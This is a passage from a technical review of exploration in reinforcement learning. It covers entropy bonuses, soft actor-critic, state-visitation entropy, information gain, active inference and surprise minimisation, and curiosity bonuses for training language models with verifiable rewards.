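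For the same reason, this agent doesn't get stuck in front of a noisy screen. The button that shows 16 random images has the same value to the agent as a button that does nothing. But the agent can be drawn to useless choices. At α = 1, a room with four worthless buttons has a soft value of ln 4, about 1.39, so the agent prefers it to a room with a single button worth 1.

The policy also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Listing the action worth 0 nine times instead of once lowers the probability of the action worth 1 from 0.731 to 0.232 at α = 1, even though the copies add no information and don't make the task harder to learn.

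Policy entropy also does little to help an agent find a reward that requires a long sequence of correct moves. In the task of twenty correct moves, suppose every state offers the same four moves and every attempt has the same length. Until the first success, choosing at random maximizes the entropy bonus, so the agent succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The bonus mainly stops an agent that has already found some reward from settling too early on one action.

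### Soft actor-critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) turned this theory into a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The theoretical version alternates between computing the soft values of the current policy and moving the policy towards the softmax of those values. With a finite number of actions, this provably converges to the best policy in the class the designer allows.

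Soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates both steps with neural networks:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition in a replay buffer.
2. Two networks learn soft values of actions from the buffer, and the algorithm uses the lower of their estimates because a single estimate tends to be too high.
3. A policy network outputs a mean and a spread for each action, and trains to reduce its KL divergence from the softmax distribution.

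Because SAC can learn from old transitions, it needs less new experience than methods that require fresh data for every update. Haarnoja and colleagues compared it with several other algorithms on simulated control tasks, with five runs each. It matched them on the easier tasks and beat them by a large margin on the harder ones. DDPG, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, made no progress on a four-legged "ant" or on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions.

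These comparisons mix the effect of entropy with other design choices. A closer test removed SAC's entropy bonus and replaced its learned randomness with fixed-size noise. Results on the humanoid then varied much more between runs, which suggests that the bonus and the learned randomness together make training more stable, but doesn't show how much each contributes. After training, the agent usually scored higher when it took the mean action instead of sampling one, so the randomness was more useful for learning than for performing the task.

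The temperature must be chosen carefully because, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the scale of the rewards affects the best policy. In the two-action example, doubling the rewards raises the probability of the better action from 0.731 to 0.881, just as halving α would. In tests on the ant, SAC with small rewards acted almost at random and failed to make use of the rewards. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck with a poor policy.

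Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues therefore had the algorithm adjust α automatically (*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, 2018). The designer sets a target for the average policy entropy, and α rises when the entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. This largely removed the need to tune α for each task. They also used the method on a real four-legged robot and a robotic hand.

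The usual target entropy is −1 nat per action dimension. Like surprisal, entropy can be negative for continuous quantities. This target corresponds to a uniform choice from an interval 0.37 units wide, in whatever units the designer uses for actions. At this target the entropy bonus is negative, so, as with other negative bonuses, the agent has a slight incentive to end episodes early.

### Spreading visits over states

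An agent that acts at random often covers little ground. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a circular corridor of 100 rooms. If it moves left or right at random, its policy entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, but it typically ends about ten rooms from where it started. If it always moves left, its policy entropy is zero, yet it visits every room once.

State-visitation entropy measures the second kind of variety. Let

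d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t. This is the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends in state s. The objective is the entropy of this distribution:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

It is the expected surprisal of the agent's current state, for an observer who knows only how often the agent visits each state.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) shows that this objective is hard to maximise by adjusting the policy directly, because it isn't a concave function of the policy. Averaging two good policies can give a worse one. For example, a ball might drop past one peg, then past one of two lower pegs, and land in one of three cups. At each peg, the agent chooses the probability of sending the ball left.

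| Policy | Left at top peg | Left at lower left peg | Left at lower right peg | Shares of the three cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

Both original policies fill the cups evenly, but their average doesn't, because the probabilities along a path multiply. If the agent instead tosses a coin before the drop to choose one of the two policies and follows it all the way down, the cups fill evenly. The visits of such a mixture are exactly the average of its policies' visits, and entropy is a concave function of the visits.

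The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues builds a mixture of this kind:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
3. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, which is −ln d(s) − 1.
4. Train a new policy to maximise this reward.
5. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, multiply the other weights by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

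The −1 is the same for every state, so the reward is in effect the state's surprisal under the mixture. Suppose the mixture spends 70%, 20% and 10% of its time in three rooms. The rewards are then 0.51, 2.32 and 3.32 bits, so the new policy goes to the third room. If it can spend all its time there and η is 0.1, the shares become 63%, 18% and 19%, and the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.32 bits. The second room is now the rarest, so the next policy goes there. The mixture covers all three rooms, though each policy in it may visit very little on its own.

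A state with no visits would have infinite surprisal, so the algorithm adds a small constant to d(s) inside the logarithm. This affects the guarantee on how many rounds the algorithm needs to come within ε of the best possible value. For smooth objectives, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but for entropy it is proportional to the number of states divided by ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 90 states and an ε of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 22 million rounds, each of which trains a policy.

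In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Hazan and colleagues tested the method on a car in a valley (90 grid cells), a pendulum (64 cells) and the simulated ant. Entropy rose within a small number of rounds in all three, and over 20 runs the ant reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew. They compared the method only with an agent that acted at random, so these tests don't show whether it explores better than a count-based bonus.

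The tests also replaced entropy with a different objective, reducing the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the distribution of the agent's visits. This puts more weight on rarely visited states. A state that takes up 1% of the agent's time then gives 50 times the reward of one that takes up half, compared with 6.6 times when the reward is surprisal.

### Measuring entropy by distance

Visit counts are of little use when a state consists of many numbers. Hazan and colleagues reduced the ant's state from 29 numbers to seven, but the grid still had about 194 million cells. Counting also treats two nearly identical postures as entirely different if they fall in neighbouring cells.

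Later methods estimate surprisal from distances instead. Take n visited states, each described by D numbers, and let R be the distance from one state to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius R around the state contains k of the n points, and its volume is proportional to Rᴰ. The density there is therefore roughly proportional to k/(nRᴰ), which gives

surprisal ≈ D ln R + constant

The agent gets more reward for a state that lies far from the others it has visited. If two numbers describe each state, doubling the distance adds 2 bits to the reward. Mirco Mutti and colleagues used an entropy estimate based on such distances in 2021. Younggyo Seo and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to images the same year, measuring distances between the features that a random network computed from them.

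The method needs no density model, but like squared error it depends on how the designer encodes and scales the observations.

### Noise counts as variety

Randomness in the environment raises state-visitation entropy whenever the state includes the random part. Suppose an agent can divide its time freely between 16 quiet places and a screen that shows one of 16 images at random. There are 32 states, so the highest possible entropy is 5 bits, and the agent reaches it by spending half its time at the screen. If the screen has 1,024 images, the policy that maximizes entropy spends 98.5% of its time there.

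In general, the best share of time to spend in a place is proportional to exp(h), where h is the entropy, in nats, of what the agent sees there. This is a softmax with entropy in place of reward.

RND's bonus for watching images fades as they become familiar, but a reward for state-visitation entropy doesn't. It depends only on where the agent spends its time, so an agent that has memorised every image still gains as much by watching them. Distance-based entropy estimates have the same weakness, and two frames of random static can be far apart even though they look alike to a person.

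*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which one initial action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Under every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy, the agent instead moves to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there, so anyone who later reads its history can only guess the fact.

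Viteri and colleagues also analyse the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards the entropy of the agent's action plus the entropy of the next state given that action. In an example with five states, the best policy under this reward looks up the unknown fact only a third of the time. Both results concern ideal policies in environments they built for the purpose, so the results show a wrong incentive but not how often a trained agent would follow it.

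The remedy depends on how the designer defines a state. If the designer measures entropy over the agent's position alone, the images on the screen add nothing to the entropy. This works only if the designer knows in advance which parts of the observation matter.

### MaxInfoRL: adding information gain

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, keep the policy entropy and add information gain, so that the agent's randomness leans towards actions that will teach it something. Their policy is

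π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α + I(s, a))

where I(s, a) is the information gain about the rules of the environment, including its rewards. It comes from the same derivation as the softmax policy, with αI added to the return of each action.

In the example of two actions worth 1 and 0 at α = 1, the second could be a press of button C, whose wiring is still unknown. Counting only the immediate information gain of ln 2 nats then raises the probability of pressing C from 0.269 to 0.424. After one press there is nothing left to learn, so the probability returns to 0.269. If the second action were instead a press of button B, the known fair coin, its probability would stay at 0.269 throughout.

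The combined bonus can also be written as a single entropy:

policy entropy + information gain = joint entropy of action, next state and reward − entropy of the noise

If the noise has the same entropy everywhere, as Sukhija and colleagues assume, the last term, which subtracts that entropy, is constant. The agent then maximises the joint entropy of its actions and outcomes under its own predictions. The maximum occupancy principle does not subtract the entropy of the noise, so noisier places give more reward. Where noise varies between places, an agent needs the subtraction to distinguish what it has not yet learned from what is random.

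The algorithm estimates information gain from the disagreement among several neural networks that predict the next state and reward:

I(s, a) ≈ Σ ln(1 + σⱼ²/σ²)

where σⱼ² is the variance of their predictions for the j-th number and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula omits the factor of ½ in the information gain of a Gaussian, but the weight on the bonus can absorb it.

Policy entropy and information gain differ in scale, so each has its own weight. SAC's rule sets the weight on entropy. A similar rule raises the weight on information gain whenever the current policy's information gain is lower than that of a slowly updated copy of the policy.

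A simpler version modifies ε-greedy exploration so that, with probability ε, the agent takes the action with the highest intrinsic value instead of a random one. It often did as well as the main method, but it requires a second policy and a hand-chosen schedule for ε.

### Results and cost of MaxInfoRL

The experiments combined the method with SAC and with algorithms that learn from camera images, with five runs per setting. On standard simulated control tasks, the SAC version consistently performed at or near the top. The baselines included plain SAC, two agents that spent the first quarter of training on curiosity alone, and two that added an intrinsic reward to the task reward. Each baseline did well on some tasks and failed on others. On a simulated humanoid robot, the method beat plain SAC at walking and running but was slightly slower to learn standing, which requires hardly any exploration.

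A harder test penalized the agent for large actions. Random movements then immediately lower the reward, so an agent can easily learn to do nothing. Plain SAC did poorly with a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker, while the version with information gain did best. That version also learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. One baseline adjusted the weight on its intrinsic reward automatically, but the weight soon fell to nearly zero and the agent stopped exploring.

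The most informative experiment removed the random noise from the actions. On a humanoid learning to walk from camera images, the standard algorithm earned little reward without noise. When information gain was added, the noise-free version did better than the standard algorithm with noise. On this task, then, an agent rewarded for information gain did not need random actions to explore. A bonus based on RND, used in place of information gain, also beat plain SAC, though by less, so part of the benefit comes from having any directed bonus.

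Training several predictive networks takes extra time. In one implementation, 100,000 steps took 39 minutes instead of 17, and in a faster one they took 7.3 minutes instead of 5.6.

The treatment of noise is less convincing. Sukhija and colleagues fixed σ at 0.001 instead of learning it. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the networks disagree as much as they would if each had seen its own 100 samples. The formula then gives a bonus of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for the correct σ. An agent with this setting could stay at a noisy place long after it had learned what it could there. The tests couldn't reveal this problem because they used simulated bodies with no added screen or other distracting source.

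The convergence proof assumes that the information gain of each action is fixed, although the gain shrinks as the agent learns. The algorithm also normalises the bonus, as VIME does, which can cancel some of that shrinkage.

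## Agents that minimise surprise

The methods described so far reward an agent for surprise or for some part of it. Other researchers give agents the opposite goal of keeping their observations predictable. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built his free-energy principle on this idea, arguing that living things survive by avoiding states that are improbable for their kind, such as dehydration.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, suggest how seeking surprise and minimising it could both be right. In many standard test environments, an agent sees little that is new until it does something skilful. Elsewhere, weather, accidents and other agents constantly cause new events, and the agent needs skill to keep things steady, which is why people build and heat houses. One plan can also serve both goals. A robot building a shelter goes through many unfamiliar states, but once it is inside,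 its observations hardly change.

### Free energy as an upper bound on surprisal

Suppose a hidden state x, such as whether a door is open, gives rise to an observation o, such as a sensor reading. To compute the surprisal of o, the agent has to add up p(o, x) over every possible x, which is infeasible when x describes a whole scene. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, argues that an agent therefore cannot measure its surprise, but can measure a quantity that bounds it. For any belief q(x) about the hidden state, the variational free energy is

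F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(o, x)]

Since p(o, x) = p(o) p(x|o), this equals

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(x) ‖ p(x|o))

The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. The two are equal when q is the exact Bayesian belief.

Free energy also splits in a way that is easier to compute:

F = average of [−ln p(o|x)] under q + D(q(x) ‖ p(x))

The first term measures how badly the belief explains the observation, and the second measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. When the update is exact, the second term is the Bayesian surprise.

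If a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and a sensor is right nine times in ten, a reading of "open" has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the agent ignores the reading and keeps even odds, its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it updates to 90% "open", its free energy falls to 1 bit, made up of 0.47 bits for the imperfect fit between belief and reading and 0.53 bits for the change of belief. No other belief gives a lower value. To reduce the surprisal itself, the agent has to improve its model or act so that it receives observations the model predicts. Friston calls this use of action active inference.

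### Expected free energy

An agent that plans ahead does not yet know what it will observe. In active inference, the designer expresses its goals as a distribution p̃(o), which gives high probability to the observations the agent should obtain. The expected free energy of an action a is

G(a) = expected value of [ln q(x|a) − ln p̃(o, x)]

where q(x|a) is the agent's belief about the hidden state if it takes the action, before it sees the result. The usual derivation sets p̃(o, x) = p̃(o) q(x|o, a), which combines the preferred observations with the agent's ordinary way of interpreting them. Then

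G(a) = expected value of [−ln p̃(o)] − expected value of [ln q(x|o, a) − ln q(x|a)]

The first term, the goal term, is the expected surprisal of the outcome under the preferences. The second is the information gain about x. An agent that minimises G seeks both preferred observations and information.

The table applies this to the four buttons, where x is the unknown wiring or bias. All values are in bits. In the last two columns, the agent prefers a lit lamp with a probability of 0.7 or 0.9.

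| Button | Information gain | G with a preference of 0.7 | G with a preference of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always lights | 0 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| B: known fair coin | 0 | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| C: fixed wiring | 1 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| D: coin of unknown bias | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.46 |

With the weaker preference, the agent first tests C, but with the stronger one, it presses A and never learns how C works. It does not choose the known coin in either case.

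Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that curiosity does not follow from avoiding surprise, because the expected free energy G is not simply the free energy the agent will have in the future. A change of belief raises free energy but lowers G. They derive a more direct extension of free energy to the future, which is an upper bound on the goal term just as free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. G is this quantity minus the information gain, and subtracting the information gain is what produces the curiosity.

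Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the direct extension would explore as little as possible, which seems too strong. If the agent's beliefs are exact, the direct extension equals the goal term alone, so the agent would ignore information rather than avoid it. With the preference of 0.7, it would give B, C and D the same score of 1.13 bits.

Their own proposal is to minimise the divergence of the agent's predictions from its preferences. This keeps the information gain and has a clearer justification, but it also rewards noise. Button B would score 0.13 bits, the same as C, because a fair coin is quite close to the preferred mix of lit and dark.

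### The dark-room objection

An agent that only minimises surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Given the four buttons, it should press A forever. Animals play and explore, so the principle seems wrong about them.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a debate between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston replies that surprise depends on both the observations and the agent's model. A dark room has low entropy, but an animal whose model predicts light, food and company would find it very surprising and leave. Cave animals have evolved a different model and do stay in the dark.

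Thornton replies that if agents may have any model at all, the claim that they minimise surprise is true by definition. If they have no substantial model, the claim has content, but it implies that they would go to the dark room. He imagines four robot cameras at a football ground that all minimise surprise and see the same pink blob, and differ only in how they assign probabilities. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees.

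Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where the fit survive and survival shows fitness. He adds that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that selection favours it. Clark objects that many species share the same wood, each with its own way of life, so the environment alone does not determine a single best model. The objection is a serious problem for Friston's reply, because the explanation of an animal's behaviour then depends on where its particular expectations came from.

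The reply also leaves curiosity unexplained. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates why agents avoid empty environments from why they explore new states. Prior expectations can explain only the avoidance. Some defenders say that an agent leaves the dark room because it optimistically expects information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out the dark would be just as "optimistic", since it too expects to end up in its characteristic state.

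### Is this reward under another name?

For the goal term, yes. Take any reward r(o) and a temperature α, and define the preferences as

p̃(o) = exp(r(o)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

−ln p̃(o) = ln Z − r(o)/α

Because ln Z is constant, the action with the lowest expected surprisal has the highest expected reward. The conversion also works in reverse, with α ln p̃(o) as the reward. The constant matters only if the agent can change the length of an episode.

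A designer who chooses an agent's preferences also sets the weight of its curiosity, and so faces the same choice as with β, the weight on an intrinsic reward. A preference of 0.7 for a lit lamp makes it worth 1.22 bits more than a dark one, and a preference of 0.9 makes it worth 3.17 bits more. Raising the preference from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying the weight on information gain by 0.39.

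Active inference is a coherent way to combine a goal with information gain. But once p̃ is fixed in advance to describe what the agent should obtain, "surprise" no longer reflects what the agent has experienced. An agent that learns its expectations from its own observations is a more direct test of the original idea.

### SMiRL: staying in familiar states

Surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL) works this way. At the start of each episode, the agent has an empty record of states. It then repeats these steps:

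1. It acts and observes the new state s.
2. It receives the reward ln p(s), where p is a model fitted to the earlier states of the episode.
3. It adds s to the record and refits the model.

The reward is the negative surprisal of the state. In Tetris, the model stores how often each square has been full and treats the squares as independent. If a square was empty on nine of the last ten boards, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when it is empty again and −2.30 when it is full. Because new blocks keep arriving, the agent can only maintain a familiar board by clearing rows.

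The same board can earn a different reward later in the episode, because the record has changed. The policy therefore receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, along with the state. This makes the reward a fixed function of the agent's input, so standard learning algorithms apply. The agent can also learn to accept surprise now to make later states familiar.

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM and RND, without giving any of them the task's reward. On a small Tetris board, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly, matching an agent trained to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. ICM and RND got worse at both games over time, and in Tetris they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing the blocks. These results are averages of six runs.

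In the robot tasks, a simulated humanoid had to avoid falling. Agents trained with SMiRL learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them, and to jump forward on a platform that moved backwards. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since falls produce many unusual states.

Adding a novelty bonus to SMiRL helped when a predictable state was hard to find. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room were in different places each time. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With a count-based novelty bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early on and lowered it later. A novelty bonus also improved the agent's walking on the moving platform. The two rewards are compatible partly because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent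 has experienced, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

A version of the dark room appeared in these experiments. In Doom, SMiRL learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned it to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by piling all the pieces in one tower, so they made the episode continue after a loss, with the old record intact. Success in both games therefore depended on these changes as well as on the reward.

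A designer can also give SMiRL a goal by filling its record in advance, so that the record plays the role of p̃. When Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of a chequerboard pattern, the agent arranged Tetris blocks to resemble the picture. Starting the record with examples of walking, and adding the reward for the walking task, made a humanoid learn faster and fall less.

### Why the environment has to be unstable

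In a static maze, an agent can make every state familiar by standing still, so SMiRL needs an environment that becomes disordered unless the agent acts well. To measure whether environments have this property, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, by RND and by a random agent. The table shows the differences from the random agent, averaged over three runs.

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
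|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, "Defend the Line" | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, "Take Cover" | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris and Doom, random behaviour produces about as much variety as RND, while SMiRL produces much less. In Berzerk, an agent can easily add variety but remove little. Berseth and colleagues use the sum to judge stability, and they expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because the sum is not clearly negative there.

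However, the sum does not show how much each agent changed the entropy, or in which direction. Gravitar's sum is close to zero because the agents can change the entropy strongly in both directions. River Raid's is 0.3 because RND ended up with less entropy than the random agent and SMiRL with more, the opposite of what each method is meant to do.

### An agent that chooses its direction

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent find out which direction suits its environment. Before each episode, it chooses between SMiRL's reward and the same reward with the opposite sign. The choice is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. After the episode, the chosen option receives the score

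|H − H_random| / |H_random|

where H is the entropy of the model fitted to the episode's states and H_random is the average for an agent that acts at random. The idea is that a random agent exerts no control, so a large difference in either direction is a sign of control.

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 20, minimising lowers entropy to 8, and maximising raises it to 22. Minimising then scores 0.6 and maximising scores 0.1, so the agent will mostly minimise. It also gives a bonus to the option it has tried less often, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

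In a maze where nothing moved by itself, the agent that always minimised surprise stood still. The agent that always maximised surprise found the goal, and the adaptive agent learned to maximise it too. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, catching a butterfly removed a source of change, so the minimiser caught them and the maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise there and caught more than half of the butterflies. It also minimised surprise in Tetris, where it did better than an agent rewarded for clearing rows. All these results come from five runs per setting.

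The method failed when random behaviour was already good at the task. On a small map, a random agent caught most of the butterflies, and catching or avoiding them moved the entropy about equally far from the random agent's level. The adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. The same happened on the large map when the butterflies were densely packed. At medium densities, the agent went back and forth between the two goals.

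Hugessen and colleagues built the maze and the butterfly field to show the contrast, so their tests on simplified versions of five existing Atari games are more informative. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, and in Breakout, the adaptive agent did nearly as well as an agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one. Playing these three games well does not depend on controlling entropy, so entropy gave the adaptive agent no useful learning signal.

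The score also counts noise as control. If a maximiser spends all its time at a screen of random images and a random agent passes it only occasionally, the difference in entropy is large. For continuous observations, H_random depends on the units and can be close to zero, so the size of the score is partly arbitrary. This matters because the agent weighs the score against a fixed bonus for trying the other option.

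### Active inference on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often matches classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but the studies it cites are from 2018 to 2021. It adds that most practical agents still depend on a learned model of the environment, and often on explicit planning.

*AXIOM* (2025) reports the most detailed recent test. Its agent divides each image into objects, learns how they move and interact, and plans by minimising expected free energy. The developers compared it with two strong deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games they had designed themselves. Each agent had only 10,000 steps, and the results are averages of ten runs.

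AXIOM's developers state that it matched or beat BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but their table shows higher average scores for AXIOM in six games, ties for first in two, and lower averages in Cross and Drive. Some leads are large. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206, compared with 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3.

The information-gain term does not explain this success. Without it, AXIOM had a higher average score in eight of the ten games and beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in nine. In Cross, removing the term raised the score from −68 to −7. The developers' explanation is that the term led the agent to informative states with negative rewards. The scores include everything the agent lost while learning, so exploration had little time to improve them in only 10,000 steps. AXIOM's advantage over the other two agents probably comes mainly from its model of objects, which suits games made of a few single-coloured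 shapes. The developers leave Atari to future work.

Active inference has mostly dealt with environments described by only a few numbers, so *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a game similar to Pong. It reports on more than 10,000 simulated agents and leaves for later work more efficient ways of choosing which plans to evaluate.

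## Language models rewarded for their own uncertainty or certainty

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program uses these probabilities to draw the next token. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the token probabilities are the policy. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

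Some answers can earn a reward without a human judge. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run generated code against a set of tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used algorithm for such tasks, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
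2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A limit on the size of each update keeps training stable.

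If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Why the answers become more alike

Policy entropy tends to fall during this training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which raising the probability of successful answers concentrates the distribution, so the model tries fewer alternatives. It then finds fewer new successes, and the next updates reinforce an even narrower set. In the extreme case, known as entropy collapse, the answers in a group are nearly identical and get the same reward, so learning stops.

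Correct methods can disappear along with wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.6 and by method B with probability 0.1, and both always work. With probability 0.3 it uses method C, which always fails. The average reward is 0.7. If the probabilities come from a softmax over scores, the policy gradient changes each score in proportion to

probability of the method × (its reward − average reward)

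which is +0.18 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.21 for C. A gains on B although both are always right, simply because the model uses A more often. That does no harm on this problem, but it may on the next one, where only B works.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the collapse, and proposes reweighting their share of the update. It also finds that the models with the most severe collapse are the worst calibrated, meaning that their confidence poorly predicts whether they are right. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each draw, is an easier remedy, but it only postpones the collapse, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

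### Surprise at the world and surprise at the model's own text

When an Atari agent measures surprisal, the surprise is about what the game did. Plain text generation has no counterpart to this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness is in the policy. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state has a surprisal of zero. The only surprisal left is that of the choice itself,

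−ln π(token | text so far)

In the four-button example, this would be the surprisal of which button the agent pressed, not of what the lamp did.

Rewarding a language model for this surprisal creates a version of the noisy TV problem, because the model can produce the noise itself. If it chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, every token would have a surprisal of 11.9 nats, and the resulting gibberish would never become easier to predict.

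In some settings, the model does receive information from outside the text, such as the checking program's verdict or the output of a tool. The model could predict either of these and learn something about the world from its errors, but most of the bonuses described below do not use such predictions.

### A capped bonus for perplexity

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), add a bonus for answers that the model itself considers unlikely. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is the average surprisal per token:

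B = −(1/T) Σ ln π(token t | problem and earlier tokens)

They call this quantity perplexity, although perplexity is strictly its exponential. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward from the checking program, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size relative to r, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training.

Without the cap, a wrong answer could earn more than a right one. If r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and α = ω = 1, a rambling wrong answer with 4 nats per token would get −1 + 4 = 3, while a confident correct answer with 0.2 nats per token would get 1.2. With κ = 4, no bonus can exceed 0.25, so correct answers get between 1 and 1.25 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75. The bonus can then change the ranking only among correct answers or among wrong ones.

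Within each verdict, the order is useful. Take α = 0.4 and four answers:

| Answer | Surprisal per token | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.2 | −0.92 | −1.08 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.6 | −0.76 | −0.92 |

The update reinforces unusual correct answers most and suppresses confident errors most. The second effect requires a negative reward for errors. If wrong answers get r = 0, the cap is also zero, and the bonus is the same for all of them.

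In the experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems and tested on four benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent. PPO is another training algorithm, and its "heads" are explained below.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus, constant weight | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus, linear decay | 48.7 |
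| GRPO with perplexity bonus, cosine decay | 49.7 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus, sudden removal | 50.6 |
| PPO | 46.5 |
| PPO with 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6 |

The checked reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model. The bonus adds at most 2.4 points, and only if its weight falls over time. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the headline result, so 2.4 points is probably an optimistic estimate.

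The bonus also changed the model's calibration. Under plain GRPO, correct answers at first had a lower average surprisal than wrong ones, but this gap shrank and eventually disappeared. With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

### Disagreement about the score

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward before the answer is finished. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output layers, or heads, and trained each on a different sample of the answers. They added the standard deviation of the heads' predictions to each token's advantage as a bonus, with the same kind of cap and decaying weight.

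This bonus resembles the disagreement reward for networks that predict observations, except that the heads predict the checking program's verdict. It therefore measures, at least partly, uncertainty about something outside the text, though the verdict also depends on how the model will finish its answer. The disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training problems than on two sets of problems the critic had not trained on, as expected of a measure of unfamiliarity.

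Dai and colleagues prove that the standard deviation approximates a count-based bonus when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Real language models do not meet that condition, so the falling disagreement is better evidence than the proof.

### Counting answers

Counting answers directly is difficult because a long answer almost never occurs twice. Dai and colleagues first turned each answer into a vector and sorted the vectors into cells, so that similar answers would share a count. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

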